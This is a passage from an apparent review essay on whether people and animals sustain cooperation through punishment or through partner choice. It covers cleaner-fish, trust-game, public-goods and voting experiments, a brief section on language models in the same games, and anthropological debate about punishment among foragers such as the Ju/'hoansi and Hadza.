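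Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish (their "clients"), are a well-known example. Cleaners prefer to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, so every client risks a bite. Some client species, known as visitors, roam widely enough to reach two or more cleaners, and they tend to try a different one after bad service. Other species, known as residents, have small territories with only one cleaning station, and they chase a cleaner that bites them. Bshary and Grutter, in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, found that both responses make cleaners more cooperative.

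Even clients that can leave don't always get good service. Cleaners take more mucus from clients whose mucus is nutritious, including visitors. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* points out that a client with many parasites has more to gain from letting the cleaner continue, which gives it a reason to put up with a bite. Bshary and Noë disagree about what the fish are doing. Noë thinks biting and chasing can be bargaining over the terms of cleaning. Bshary thinks a visitor goes elsewhere simply because a bad experience has changed its preferences. If Bshary is right, animals can behave as the theory predicts without comparing their options.

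### Punishing and then leaving

Barclay and Raihani (2016), in *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas*, compared players who could switch partners with players who could not, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishment. Players cooperated more when they could switch. They also punished more, although in theory people who can leave have less need to punish. Punishment did not make defectors more cooperative afterwards, so it is hard to explain as a way to get more cooperation from a partner later.

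Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, matched strong players with weak ones in a similar game. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. This suggests that punishment in the earlier game did not fail only because the players were equally powerful and could easily retaliate.

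Barclay and Raihani suggest that people punished more when they could switch partners because they could punish a defector and then leave. In the example with ten rounds left, punishing before leaving wastes a point, but an angry player may think revenge is worth it, and leaving removes the danger of retaliation. If they are right, this added safety could outweigh the reduced need to punish.

A pilot experiment by Martin and Cushman supports the point about retaliation. Participants could reward or punish a partner they would play another round with, and almost all did neither. They said afterwards that they did not want to punish someone they would meet again, because that person might defect in return.

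Arai and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from a *trust game* with 1,039 people in the United States and Japan. The truster received 100 points and could send some to the responder. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the responder decided how much to return. The truster could then spend up to 50 points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the responder. Participants played once in each role with the same partner, who was really a computer program. Half of them knew from the start that they could change partners after these two rounds, while the others expected to keep the same partner.

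When the partner returned only 20% of the tripled points, which left the truster worse off than if they had sent nothing, 44% of participants paid to punish. Among people who could leave, each point spent on punishment raised the odds of leaving by about 2%, even after Arai and colleagues controlled for the partner's behavior. The odds of leaving were therefore about 2.7 times as high for someone who spent all 50 points as for someone who spent none. Those who punished did not tend to stay and see whether the partner improved.

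People do punish partners and then leave them, but this doesn't show that they punish *because* they can leave. Telling participants that they could change partners had no effect on how much they punished. This is evidence against Barclay and Raihani's explanation, but the test was imperfect. It compared only first-round trusters, who had to play another round with the same partner before they could leave, so the partner could still retaliate.

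Some people punish a partner as they leave a relationship, but others apparently punish to repair one they think is worth saving. Martin and Cushman describe an experiment by Krasnow and colleagues in which people who had punished a defector later trusted that partner as much as one who had always cooperated. Those who had not punished the defector tended to avoid cooperating with that partner again.

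Punishment can also drive away the person punished. In Arai and colleagues' experiment, the program punished a randomly chosen half of the participants who returned less than 50%. The table shows how many of them then wanted a new partner.

| Share returned to the truster | Wanted to leave after punishment | Wanted to leave without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 33% |
| 30% or less | 44% | 32% |

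A participant who returned 40% ended up with 126 points and the truster with 114, which was as close to equal as the rules allowed. Punishment made these people far more likely to leave. Among those who returned 30% or less and left the truster with a loss, it made no significant difference. The punishment therefore mainly drove away people who had been fairly good partners. (The points had no cash value, so real money might produce a different reaction.)

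### Teaching a partner or finding a better one

Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that people punish to teach a partner and leave to find a better one. If so, people should look at different evidence for each decision.

Martin and Cushman used a dice game in which a partner could mean well and still cause a bad result. One player, the Roller, divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The fair die had a two-thirds chance of giving each player $2 and a one-third chance of giving the Roller everything. The selfish die reversed these odds. The choice of die therefore showed what the Roller intended, whatever the result.

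The other player, the Responder, decided how to react to each combination of die and result. Some Responders could add up to $2 to the Roller's earnings or take up to $2 away, at no cost to themselves. Others could keep the same Roller for another round or switch to a new one. The table shows what the 31 Responders in each condition took into account. Some reacted to both the die and the result.

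| | Could punish or reward | Could stay or leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted to the Roller's choice of die | 14 | 24 |
| Reacted to the result | 14 | 8 |
| Reacted to neither | 12 | 3 |

Intentions and results mattered equally for punishment and reward, but decisions to leave depended mostly on intentions. Because there were so few Responders, the statistical tests depend on whether people who reacted to neither the die nor the result are included. If they are left out, the two conditions differ significantly only in how many people reacted to the result, and if they are included, only in how many reacted to the die. Both differences were significant when Martin and Cushman added answers from the Rollers, who had said how they would respond as Responders.

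Ignoring the result of a roll makes sense for someone choosing a partner, because one roll doesn't affect the next. A Roller who keeps using the fair die gives the Responder $1.33 per round on average, and one who keeps using the selfish die gives $0.67.

Punishing people for a bad result can teach them to prevent it, even when nobody intended it. Suppose a tenant floods a shared kitchen because she did not know the tap leaked. If her flatmates charge her for the repair, she will probably check the tap in future. But they learn little from the flood about whether she would be a good flatmate next year.

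A weakness of this explanation is that the game gave Responders nothing to teach. Those who could punish would not play with the same Roller again, and a Roller who chose the fair die had already done everything possible to be fair. Martin and Cushman reply that people punish out of a general retributive impulse, which is useful often enough to persist even though it achieves nothing in cases like this. They add that automatic punishment has an advantage over calculated punishment, because a partner can make a calculating punisher give up by stubbornly refusing to learn.

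This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Some Responders may just have wanted to even out unequal payoffs. But a wish for equality doesn't explain why people in an earlier experiment by Cushman and colleagues punished a bad result more when the partner had some control over it.

Rollers also chose the fair die less often when the Responder could punish or reward them (5 of 28) than when the Responder could leave (14 of 27). The threat of punishment was very weak because the Responder's decision took effect only one time in twelve. The selfish die earned a Roller 67 cents more on average, while even the difference between the largest reward and the largest punishment was worth only 33 cents. But being left cost the Roller no money, since the game continued with someone else. Martin and Cushman suggest that people dislike rejection more than a small risk of a fine, or that the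 small financial incentive weakened their wish to be fair for its own sake.

### Bias against outsiders

In *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) used a similar game to test whether people treat members of their own group more leniently. Across two studies, 1,667 people played for a dollar per round, once with a member of their own group and once with an outsider. In one study the groups were almost meaningless, since people joined "Team Cat" or "Team Owl" based on the first word they found in a puzzle. In the other, the groups reflected participants' political positions.

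People punished outsiders more than members of their own group, but they were no more likely to reject outsiders. Loustau and colleagues again explain this by the different purposes of the two responses. Punishment shows others what behaviour a person will tolerate, and people may tolerate less from outsiders. Someone deciding whether to keep a partner wants to know how that partner will behave, and can learn little about that from a label such as "Team Owl".

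The design may have hidden some bias in rejection, though. Anyone who rejected a partner got another from that partner's group, so a participant who disliked outsiders could not avoid them by rejecting one. People might be more likely to reject a flatmate from another country than one from their own if the replacement could be a compatriot.

In the first study, which had a final sample of 659 people, an unequal result also made rejection more likely. The effect was only marginal in Martin and Cushman's much smaller experiment. Bad luck therefore affects decisions to leave too, and the contrast with punishment is probably one of degree.

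### When others can easily find new partners

Biological market theory's prediction about leaving or punishing a bad partner concerns the options of the person making that choice. Arai and colleagues were also interested in the partner's options. A partner who can easily find someone else may leave if punished and is more likely to stay if treated well.

Researchers measured *relational mobility*, how many opportunities people in a society have to form new relationships. Participants rated statements about the people around them, such as "They have many chances to get to know other people." Average scores are higher in the United States than in Japan.

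People who thought that others had many such opportunities punished less and generally returned more. Someone whose estimate was one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six people's) spent roughly 2 fewer points on punishment, or nearly 4 fewer if the partner had returned only 20%. Japanese participants with estimates that high also returned about 5 percentage points more of the tripled points, but Americans did so only if they knew that they and their partner could separate. Participants' estimates of their own opportunities did not help to predict either behaviour, which fits the idea that what matters is whether the other person can leave.

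The differences between the two countries do not follow the same pattern. Americans punished more and returned less than Japanese participants who had similar views of other people's opportunities. In the first round, 30% of Japanese responders returned at least 60% of the points, compared with 13% of Americans. So we cannot infer how much people in a country punish from how easily they can change partners.

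The link between perceived opportunities and behaviour is also only a correlation. People who find others friendly and approachable might rate their opportunities highly and treat a stranger generously for that reason alone. After one round with a partner, participants responded to how that partner had behaved, and their general expectations no longer predicted how much they returned or whether they punished a defector. Beliefs about how easily people in general can move on to new partners may therefore matter little in a household or work crew whose members know each other well.

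### Gossip and fines in groups

All of these experiments with people used pairs, and those of Martin and Cushman, Loustau and colleagues, and Arai and colleagues lasted only a round or two with any one partner. They are good evidence of how people react to a stranger's first offence. They can't show whether a standing threat of punishment would sustain cooperation in a lasting group, or whether people would leave a free-rider if that meant leaving several good colleagues too. Group members can also warn others about a free-rider, which isn't possible in an isolated pair.

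In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) had 216 people play a public goods game in groups of four. Everyone received 10 points per round, and each contributed point returned half a point to every member. Participants played three versions of the game for six rounds each, joining a new group after every round and never meeting anyone twice in the same version. One version was the basic game. A second let participants send a note about one member to that person's next group. A third also let groups use these notes to decide whether to exclude someone for a round, which required at least two votes.

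| Game | Contribution in the first round | Average contribution over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Gossip alone raised contributions but did not stop them from declining over time. Contributions rose over time only when groups could act on the gossip. The average of 7.1 points includes a zero for each excluded person, so those who were allowed to play gave a little over 8 points on average.

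People used more than 80% of their opportunities to gossip and wrote mostly about low contributors. The worse the notes about someone, the more likely the next group was to exclude that person. Groups never excluded their highest contributors. After being excluded, people raised their contributions by 2.9 points, compared with 0.3 points for others over the same period.

In the early rounds, earnings were lower in the game with exclusion than in the other two, because excluding a free-rider reduced the group's total earnings. If three members contribute everything and the fourth nothing, each contributor earns 15 points and the free-rider 25. Excluding the free-rider leaves the contributors with 15 each, so the group loses 25 points. By the fifth round, individual earnings were highest in the game with exclusion, and by the sixth, group earnings were too.

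Feinberg and colleagues did not test fines, but a later experiment with 265 Americans compared them with gossip. It used the same payoffs and formed new groups in each of four rounds. Some participants could gossip by sending notes, some could fine another member by paying 1 point to take away 3, some could do both, and some could do neither, but nobody could exclude anyone.

People contributed an average of 7.4 points with gossip and 6.4 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They contributed 7.2 with fines and 6.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows average earnings over the four rounds, calculated from the reported differences between conditions. Each person would have earned 80 points if everyone had cooperated fully, and 40 if no one had cooperated.

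| | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Without gossip | 63.3 | 48.5 |
| With gossip | 66.7 | 61.8 |

Gossip increased earnings by only about 3 points without fines, but by about 13 with them. Most of its benefit came from limiting the damage that fines did. People fined each other less when they could also gossip, perhaps because warning the next group already gave them a way to respond.

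Participants then played a two-round trust game without gossip or fines. Those who had earlier been able to gossip sent a partner 7.9 of their 10 points, compared with 6.4 for the others, and returned a larger share of what they received. The earlier option to fine people had no significant effect on the points sent or the share returned.

However, four rounds among strangers is a poor test of fines. Contributions in the last two rounds were somewhat, but not significantly, higher with fines than without them, and in the experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, fines recovered their cost only in long games. Conditions were also unusually good for gossip, because every note contained information its readers could not have observed themselves. Members of a lasting group already know who contributes, so gossip would be most useful to them when choosing a new member or looking for another group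 to join.

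## Groups that choose their own rules of punishment

Someone looking for another group may care about its rules as well as its members. In most experiments with fines, the experimenter decides whether players can fine each other. Outside the laboratory, people often have a say, either by joining a group whose rules they like or by voting on the rules of their own group.

### Moving between a group with fines and one without

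Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment on this choice in 2006. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, describes it together with several follow-up studies. The researchers divided 84 people into seven populations of 12, and each population played 30 rounds. Every round had three steps:

1. Everyone chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, not knowing what the others were choosing.
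2. Everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into the pot of the group they had joined. The multiplier was again 1.6, however many members the group had.
3. Everyone received another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions saw one another's contributions and could spend these tokens on each other. One token either took three tokens from another member or gave that member one. In the other group, people simply kept the 20 tokens.

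After each round, everyone saw what each person in both groups had contributed and earned. The order of the list kept changing, so nobody could follow anyone from one round to the next. Each member of a group earned 52 tokens if they all contributed everything and nobody spent tokens on sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed.

The table shows how the two groups did in the first and last rounds. The last-round earnings are calculated from the reported efficiency.

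| | Chosen by | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions, round 1 | 37% | 12.7 | 38.1 |
| Without sanctions, round 1 | 63% | 7.3 | 44.4 |
| With sanctions, round 30 | 93% | 19.4 | 51.5 |
| Without sanctions, round 30 | 7% | 0 | 40 |

Most people avoided the group with sanctions at first, and those who joined it were unusually cooperative. Nearly half of them contributed at least 15 tokens in the first round, compared with 11% in the other group. Almost three-quarters of these high contributors also fined people who gave little. Those who did both made up 13% of all participants, or one or two people in a population of 12.

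Sanctions used up roughly 9.5 of the approximately 47.6 tokens that each member would have earned from contributions of 12.7 tokens. People who contributed five tokens or fewer earned 30 on average in the group with sanctions and 50 in the group without them. Anyone who copied the highest earners would have moved to the group without sanctions and contributed little, and free-riding there increased in the second round. But free-riders earn well only while other people contribute, and contributions in that group soon collapsed. From the fifth round, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other group.

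### What newcomers did

People changed their behaviour as soon as they switched groups. Of those who moved to the group with sanctions, 80% raised their contributions, and 27% went straight from contributing nothing to contributing all 20 tokens. Of those who moved the other way, about 71% cut their contributions, and 17% went from contributing all 20 tokens to contributing nothing.

About 63% of newcomers also began punishing immediately after every move to the group with sanctions, although they could have contributed, avoided fines and left the punishing to others. Gürerk interprets this as conformity, in line with Henrich and Boyd's theory that people punish because punishment is common in their group.

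Self-interest may also explain part of it, because a punisher gains when a free-rider reforms and stays. If 11 members contribute everything and a newcomer contributes nothing, six tokens spent on fines more than cancel the newcomer's gain, and a member who pays all six can recover them within three rounds. A selfish member would still prefer someone else to pay, so conformity probably matters too.

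Large groups can also divide this cost among more contributors. Six tokens shared among 11 contributors come to about half a token each, compared with 1.33 tokens each for three contributors in the four-player game. Punishment became rarer over time. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who did not, so second-order free-riding brought almost no extra earnings.

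### Rewards, fines and a replication in seven countries

The first experiment allowed both rewards and fines, so it could not show which made the group with sanctions successful. Members used about five fining tokens for every three rewarding tokens. After a person was fined, their next contribution rose by about 0.44 tokens for each fining token received, while rewards had no clear effect.

Gürerk then tested fines and rewards separately. A group that could only fine did as well as the group with both options. In a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high but later fell to low levels. Contributors rewarded people who were already contributing, so the rewards did little to change free-riders' behavior. Members also had to keep paying rewards, whereas a threatened fine costs nothing as long as everyone contributes.

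In another version, new participants saw earlier participants' results before they began. They were less reluctant to join the group with fines, reached full cooperation sooner and punished less. The early losses therefore came partly from people not knowing how well the group would eventually do.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. They set three criteria in advance for the last round. A large majority had to choose sanctions, and both contributions and earnings had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without. The results met all three criteria in five of the seven laboratories.

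The table shows the last round in each laboratory. The final column gives the estimated cost of sanctions to each member, which is what the contributions should have produced minus what members earned.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without | Cost of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 | 1.6 |
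| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 6.0 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 | 1.9 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 1.1 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 1.8 |

Oxford and Warsaw were the two exceptions, and members there were still losing five or six tokens each to sanctions in the last round. In Warsaw contributions were as high as in Utrecht, but the earnings advantage was much smaller and not statistically significant. Sanctions can therefore raise a group's contributions, but much of the benefit is lost if members keep fining each other.

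The initial reluctance to join the group with sanctions did not recur. Between 53% and 69% of people chose it in the first round, depending on the laboratory, but in every laboratory its members earned less than the others at first. Lo Iacono and colleagues also recalculated the 2006 results and found that members of the group with sanctions earned about six tokens less per round than the others before round 5 and about six more afterwards. People who expect to stay for only a few rounds therefore have good reason to avoid such a group.

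### Partner choice and punishment together

By choosing a set of rules, people in this experiment also chose whom they would be grouped with. This form of partner choice sorted people well in the first round. As in Page and colleagues' experiment with mutual rankings, however, sorting alone could not have raised total earnings. Earnings rose because people contributed more after they moved, and the prospect of fines gave them a reason to do so.

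Fines also protected contributors from free-riders, as an entry rule might have done. As in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment, nobody could turn a newcomer away, but a free-rider who followed the contributors into their group could expect a fine on arrival. Existing members enforced a norm on newcomers who had chosen to live under it, and those newcomers then helped enforce it on others.

This result does not show that punishment works better than partner choice. The losing group had no sanctions, but its members also could not refuse newcomers, expel anyone, choose individual partners or recognise a free-rider they had met before. A fair comparison would need a third group whose members could vote on who joined or stayed. Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest adding groups with ostracism, reputation or communication to the competition. In Page and colleagues' experiment, efficiency was higher with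 mutual rankings than with punishment in fixed groups.

The near-unanimous choice of sanctions at the end also overstates how much people liked them, because once most people had left the group without sanctions, returning to it was a coordination problem. A few people who wanted to cooperate there could have earned 52 tokens each, but only if they had moved together and nobody had followed to exploit them. A person who moved alone earned 40.

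### Voting on whom to punish

People who dislike a group's rules can also try to change them without leaving. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman let 40 fixed groups of four vote on whom their members could fine. The payoffs and the price of fines were the same as in Page and colleagues' experiment, so each contributed dollar returned 40 cents to every member.

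Members voted separately on whether to allow fines against people who contributed less than the group's average, exactly the average, and more than the average. A proposal passed if more members voted for it than against it. Half of the groups first played three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment, then voted three times, with each decision lasting eight rounds. The other half voted five times, first before playing and then after every six rounds.

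None of the 160 group votes allowed fines against people who contributed more than the average, even in groups that had never experienced such fines. Groups banned all punishment in 56 votes and allowed fines against low contributors in 102. In the other two, they allowed fines only against people who contributed exactly the average. Banning all punishment was the most common choice in the first vote, but by the last vote nearly all groups allowed fines against low contributors.

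About 17% of individual votes, however, favoured fines against high contributors, and low contributors were more likely than others to cast them. If these votes had been scattered at random, they would have formed a majority in only about three of the 160 group votes. Majority rule thus prevented a minority from carrying out antisocial punishment, much as it protected high contributors from expulsion in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' groups of 16.

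Ertan and colleagues measured free-riding by looking at pairs of members who had contributed different amounts and counting how often the lower contributor earned more.

| | No punishment | Unrestricted punishment | Fines against low contributors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group votes for this rule | 56 | 0 | 102 |
| Lower contributor earned more | 100% | 72% | 35% |
| Rank by contributions | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
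| Rank by earnings | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Groups contributed more with unrestricted punishment than with none, but the fines used up more than the extra contributions brought in. Restricting the fines removed much of this waste. More than a quarter of the fines in the unrestricted rounds punished people who had contributed more than average, and 11% punished people who had contributed everything.

These fines change the payoff from contributing. A player who contributes a dollar less keeps that dollar and loses 40 cents from the pot, a gain of 60 cents before fines. Under unrestricted punishment, a below-average contributor who did this was fined about 89 cents more and ended up worse off. An above-average contributor was fined 38 cents less and came out 98 cents ahead. Unrestricted fines therefore pushed people towards their group's average. When only low contributors could be fined, a below-average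 contributor who gave a dollar less was fined between 97 cents and $1.22 more, while an above-average contributor gained only the 60 cents.

The comparison with unrestricted punishment has some weaknesses. No group chose that rule, so the evidence on it comes from the three early rounds in which the experimenters imposed it. Fines rarely recover their cost in so few rounds, and members had more experience by the time they voted. In 14 of the 17 groups that later restricted punishment, contributions were higher in the first three rounds under the new rule than under unrestricted punishment, but experience may explain part of the increase.

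Groups may also follow a rule more willingly because they chose it. To separate this from the effect of the rule itself, an experimenter would have to impose the same restriction on some groups without a vote. The comparison with no punishment is more reliable because it covers longer periods and follows the same groups before and after they began to allow fines against low contributors. Both contributions and earnings rose after the change.

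Groups can also protect contributors by having a judge, rather than ordinary members, decide on punishment. In an experiment by Fehr and a co-author, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions. A judge who has not free-ridden may be less tempted to take revenge, but members then depend on one person's judgement.

### Grouping people by how they punish

Restricting fines stops people from punishing contributors, and careful selection can keep people who would punish them out of a group. In *The Ecology of Collective Action* (2004), Ones and Putterman reported an experiment at Brown University in which they sorted people by both how much they contributed and how they punished. The payoffs were the same as in the voting experiment, and 192 students played for 25 rounds in groups of four.

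The experimenters used the first five rounds to observe students in mixed groups. A computer ranked the 16 students in each session by average contribution, and again by an index that rose when they fined low contributors and fell when they fined high ones. It added the two ranks and put the four students with the best totals in one group, the next four in another, and so on. The computer sorted students this way after round 5 in some sessions and after round 15 in others. In a third set of sessions, groups were random throughout. The students did not know how the computer had formed their groups.

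Behaviour in the opening rounds predicted later cooperation well. In the sessions that sorted early, the top groups contributed almost everything. The bottom groups started higher than they finished, dropping sharply after one round together and contributing only about 40% in most rounds. Ones and Putterman suggest that members of the bottom groups at first expected the kind of punishment they had seen in mixed groups, and gave less once they noticed that hardly anyone was enforcing contributions.

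Sorting everyone by type did not necessarily help people as a whole. In the sessions that sorted late, the four kinds of group contributed 9.6, 8.8, 8.3 and 7.5 dollars on average, or about 8.5 overall, compared with 8.4 for random groups over the same rounds. The top groups did better because they had taken the most willing enforcers, who might have raised contributions in other groups.

Ones and Putterman conclude that groups are more efficient when they combine less cooperative people with people who punish free-riding, but exclude those who retaliate against cooperators. In their imaginary group of four, with two selfish members, a generous one and a keen punisher, the selfish members soon contribute to avoid fines. If a retaliator replaces one of the selfish members, the punisher and the retaliator may keep fining each other, and the remaining selfish member may see less reason to contribute.

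The students' reactions to fines support this account. Below-average contributors gave 51 to 68 cents more in the next round for every dollar they lost to fines. Those who had contributed the average or more gave 13 to 25 cents less after being fined, although the estimate for the random groups could be due to chance. A free-rider who responds to fines may therefore be a better recruit than someone who contributes a little more but attacks the people who enforce the rules.

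Because the computer combined contributions and punishment into a single ranking, the experiment cannot show exactly how much each mattered. A real group would also find retaliators harder to identify. It would need to see who had punished whom, and the members under attack could not just rely on the retaliator's account. Choosing members by how they punish requires much more information than expelling the lowest contributor.

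### Language models in the same games

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran Gürerk's design with large language models, using seven simulated players and 15 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people had contributed in the group with sanctions. Three other models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. All the models used rewards more than fines, whereas people had done the opposite. Some models trained to reason step by step often free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions and o1-preview in 51%, though o1-preview completed only one run. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, hardly free-rode on its low and medium reasoning settings.

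Punishment did not help simulated players in two studies of groups with fixed membership. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models and found that a punishment option lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine that allowed a comparison. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that punishment lowered last-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in all six sizes of one model family. Without punishment, most models in both studies kept their contributions steady or raised them over time, so fines had little decline to prevent. In three of Teo's six model sizes, the simulated players also fined high contributors more than low ones.

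## Foragers, traders and shared resources

Someone who punishes a neighbour may lose a friend or start a feud, risks that a player who fines a stranger in a laboratory doesn't face. Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity* that economists had overlooked this difference when they applied their experiments to real communities. He found no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists study sustain cooperation through costly punishment.

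Guala accepts what he calls the narrow reading of the experiments, that many people want to punish free-riders even at their own expense. He rejects the wide reading, that the experiments also show how communities keep people cooperating. People who want to punish may hold back, or leave it to an institution that makes punishing safer.

In a small camp, where people expect to live together for years and news travels fast, self-interest alone can explain why someone stops sharing with a lazy neighbour. An anthropologist who sees this can't tell whether people would also punish at a net loss. To support the wide reading, a study would have to measure what punishers lose and gain, and show that punishment makes the group cooperate better. Guala knew of no field study that had done this.

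The word "punishment" also covers acts that differ greatly in their risk to the punisher. Someone who beats a thief risks injury and revenge. Ridicule is less dangerous, and gossip is safer still because its source can stay hidden. Avoiding a free-rider may even leave a person better off, since they no longer have to help, unless the free-rider is also a good hunter or a brother-in-law. Avoiding people and moving away from them are forms of partner choice, while beatings and ridicule are partner control or norm enforcement. Gossip can serve either remedy, since people can use it to gather support for a reprimand or to warn others whom to avoid.

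### Replies to Guala

In a reply published with Guala's article, Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson object that he expects punishment to be very costly and uncoordinated. On their definition, punishment is costly if punishers lose even slightly more than they personally gain, and people may well punish together. Among the Turkana, African herders with no central authority, the community decides whether a man has shown cowardice in war, and if so, men of his age group beat him. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sent young men to execute wrongdoers. In two recorded cases, relatives who thought the execution unjustified killed the young men who had carried it out.

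Guala answers that these communities mostly made punishment less burdensome for the individual punisher. The Walbiri, another Australian people, appointed others to protect the punisher from revenge. He adds that the version of the Turkana study he saw did not measure the burden on punishers.

Both sides think that people in small societies usually punish serious offences together, and Guala doesn't deny that punishment can support cooperation. They still disagree about whether punishers lose more than they personally gain, even when they share the task. The Aranda executioners died as a result of their role, but their deaths don't show that executions made anyone more cooperative.

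Executions also seem to have had little to do with free-riding. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found reports of capital punishment in 24 of 50 foraging societies. Eleven societies reportedly executed people for intimidating the group through sorcery and five for repeated murder, but only one for theft and one for cheating when sharing meat. In a sample of ten societies, six had a close male relative of the offender do the killing, which removed the danger of revenge by the family.

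Several other replies argue that fieldworkers rarely see costly punishment because the threat alone deters free-riding. This is reasonable, since groups that could punish in long laboratory games rarely had to. Guala responds that earlier writers had presented costly punishment in the field as an established fact, and that failing to see it cannot count as evidence for it. The better test would be whether cooperation falls when a community loses the ability to punish.

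Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing object instead that ostracism and ridicule can do more harm to the group than Guala assumes. An outcast may turn to crime, and a man who contributes little to shared work may be the one who fights hardest when outsiders attack. Someone whom one member sees as a free-rider may also be another member's closest friend. These harms are hard to measure because they come later and affect people who had no part in the decision. If they are large, shunning someone may count as costly punishment even though it does little immediate harm to those who do it.

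Punishment sometimes carries little risk because the target is weak. Von Rueden and Gurven describe a low-status Tsimane man in Bolivia who moved to another village after disputes with his neighbour and his son-in-law. The next day, the neighbour harvested his crop and the son-in-law burned down his house. Neither expected retaliation, because both had strong family support and the man had few allies. Their actions do not seem to have protected cooperation.

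### Criticism among the Ju/'hoansi

Wiessner's *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) provides unusually detailed evidence of how often foragers punish and what they lose by doing so. The Ju/'hoansi live in Botswana and Namibia, and in the 1970s those she studied still got at least 90% of their food by hunting and gathering. She analysed 308 conversations from her notes of 1974 and 1996–97. Of these, 22 contained praise of another person and 171 contained criticism, which she counts as punishment.

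Most of this punishment was talk. Mockery and joking made up 22% of cases, plain complaints 41% and harsh criticism 35%. Only 2% included violent acts. But people who complained harshly were unlikely to share with the offender until their anger had passed, and part of the camp might leave for weeks. Criticism therefore often served as a warning that people might withdraw their help or their company.

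The table shows what followed when one person criticised another and when three or more people did so together.

| Outcome | One critic | Three or more critics |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response | 27 | 39 |
| Others rallied against the offender | 0 | 44 |
| Offender made or considered amends | 4 | 18 |
| Offender defended themselves | 6 | 2 |
| Others told the critic to stop | 4 | 8 |
| People refused to share or interact | 0 | 5 |
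| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 |
| Violence | 1 | 4 |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 43 | 128 |

Complaints by individuals got no visible response 63% of the time, compared with 30% for complaints by groups. Part of this difference may be because individuals mostly complained about neglected family obligations, while groups dealt with troublemaking, drunkenness and people who acted like "big shots".

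The Ju/'hoansi seldom punished free-riding. Repeated stinginess, greed or laziness accounted for only 14% of the issues people raised, and five cases concerned low effort, although every camp had capable people who produced far less than others. Lazy people instead had low standing, and partner choice left them with fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. They still kept their place in the camp, where even a poor hunter might look after children or have useful relatives elsewhere.

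Wiessner traced the effects of 124 cases of group punishment on the punishers. Eleven had some bad consequences, such as tense relations, less sharing or the loss of a camp member. None of these 11 cases concerned sharing or free-riding. In her 2012 reply to Guala, she counts only six cases as costly punishment, three of them over land. In 18 of the 124 cases, those punished visibly reformed or promised to.

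Punishment had few harmful side effects, partly because people worked to prevent them. Anyone could criticise anyone, so no single person had to do it all. Men often let women raise complaints that might have led men to fight. Everyone present took part in only 43 of the 128 group cases, and some of those who held back did so to leave the offender enough friends to stay. The most respected person in a camp took no part in the criticism in 28 of the 45 conversations where they were present. People who punished often and harshly earned the name "biting thing".

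Second-order free-riding, or leaving punishment to others, did not seem to trouble anyone. Wiessner never saw anyone punished for it, which counts against theories that rely on the threat of such punishment. She thinks the record gives some support to the idea that people punish at a net loss, because family loyalty and showing off explained little of the punishment. But she concedes that punishers benefit from living in a peaceful camp, and without a measure of that benefit, the record doesn't show whether they lost overall.

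Wiessner's notes also cannot show how much criticism contributed to cooperation, because she collected them for other purposes, several cases could stem from one offence, and there were no camps without criticism to compare. The closest thing to such a comparison is the period between 1993 and 2003, when alcohol spread, killings increased enormously, and offenders faced few consequences because punishing them had become too dangerous. This suggests that informal punishment depends on there being little risk to those who punish, but alcohol would probably have increased violence however people responded.

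### Why the Hadza cluster by cooperation

The Hadza of northern Tanzania can leave bad neighbours unusually easily. According to *Evidence against the "anomalous-is-bad" stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers*, a camp has about 20 to 30 people, moves every six to eight weeks and shares all the food its members bring back. Anyone can move to another camp at any time, and from one year to the next, people live with only about one in five of their previous campmates. If cooperators seek each other out, this mobility should give them ample opportunity to do so.

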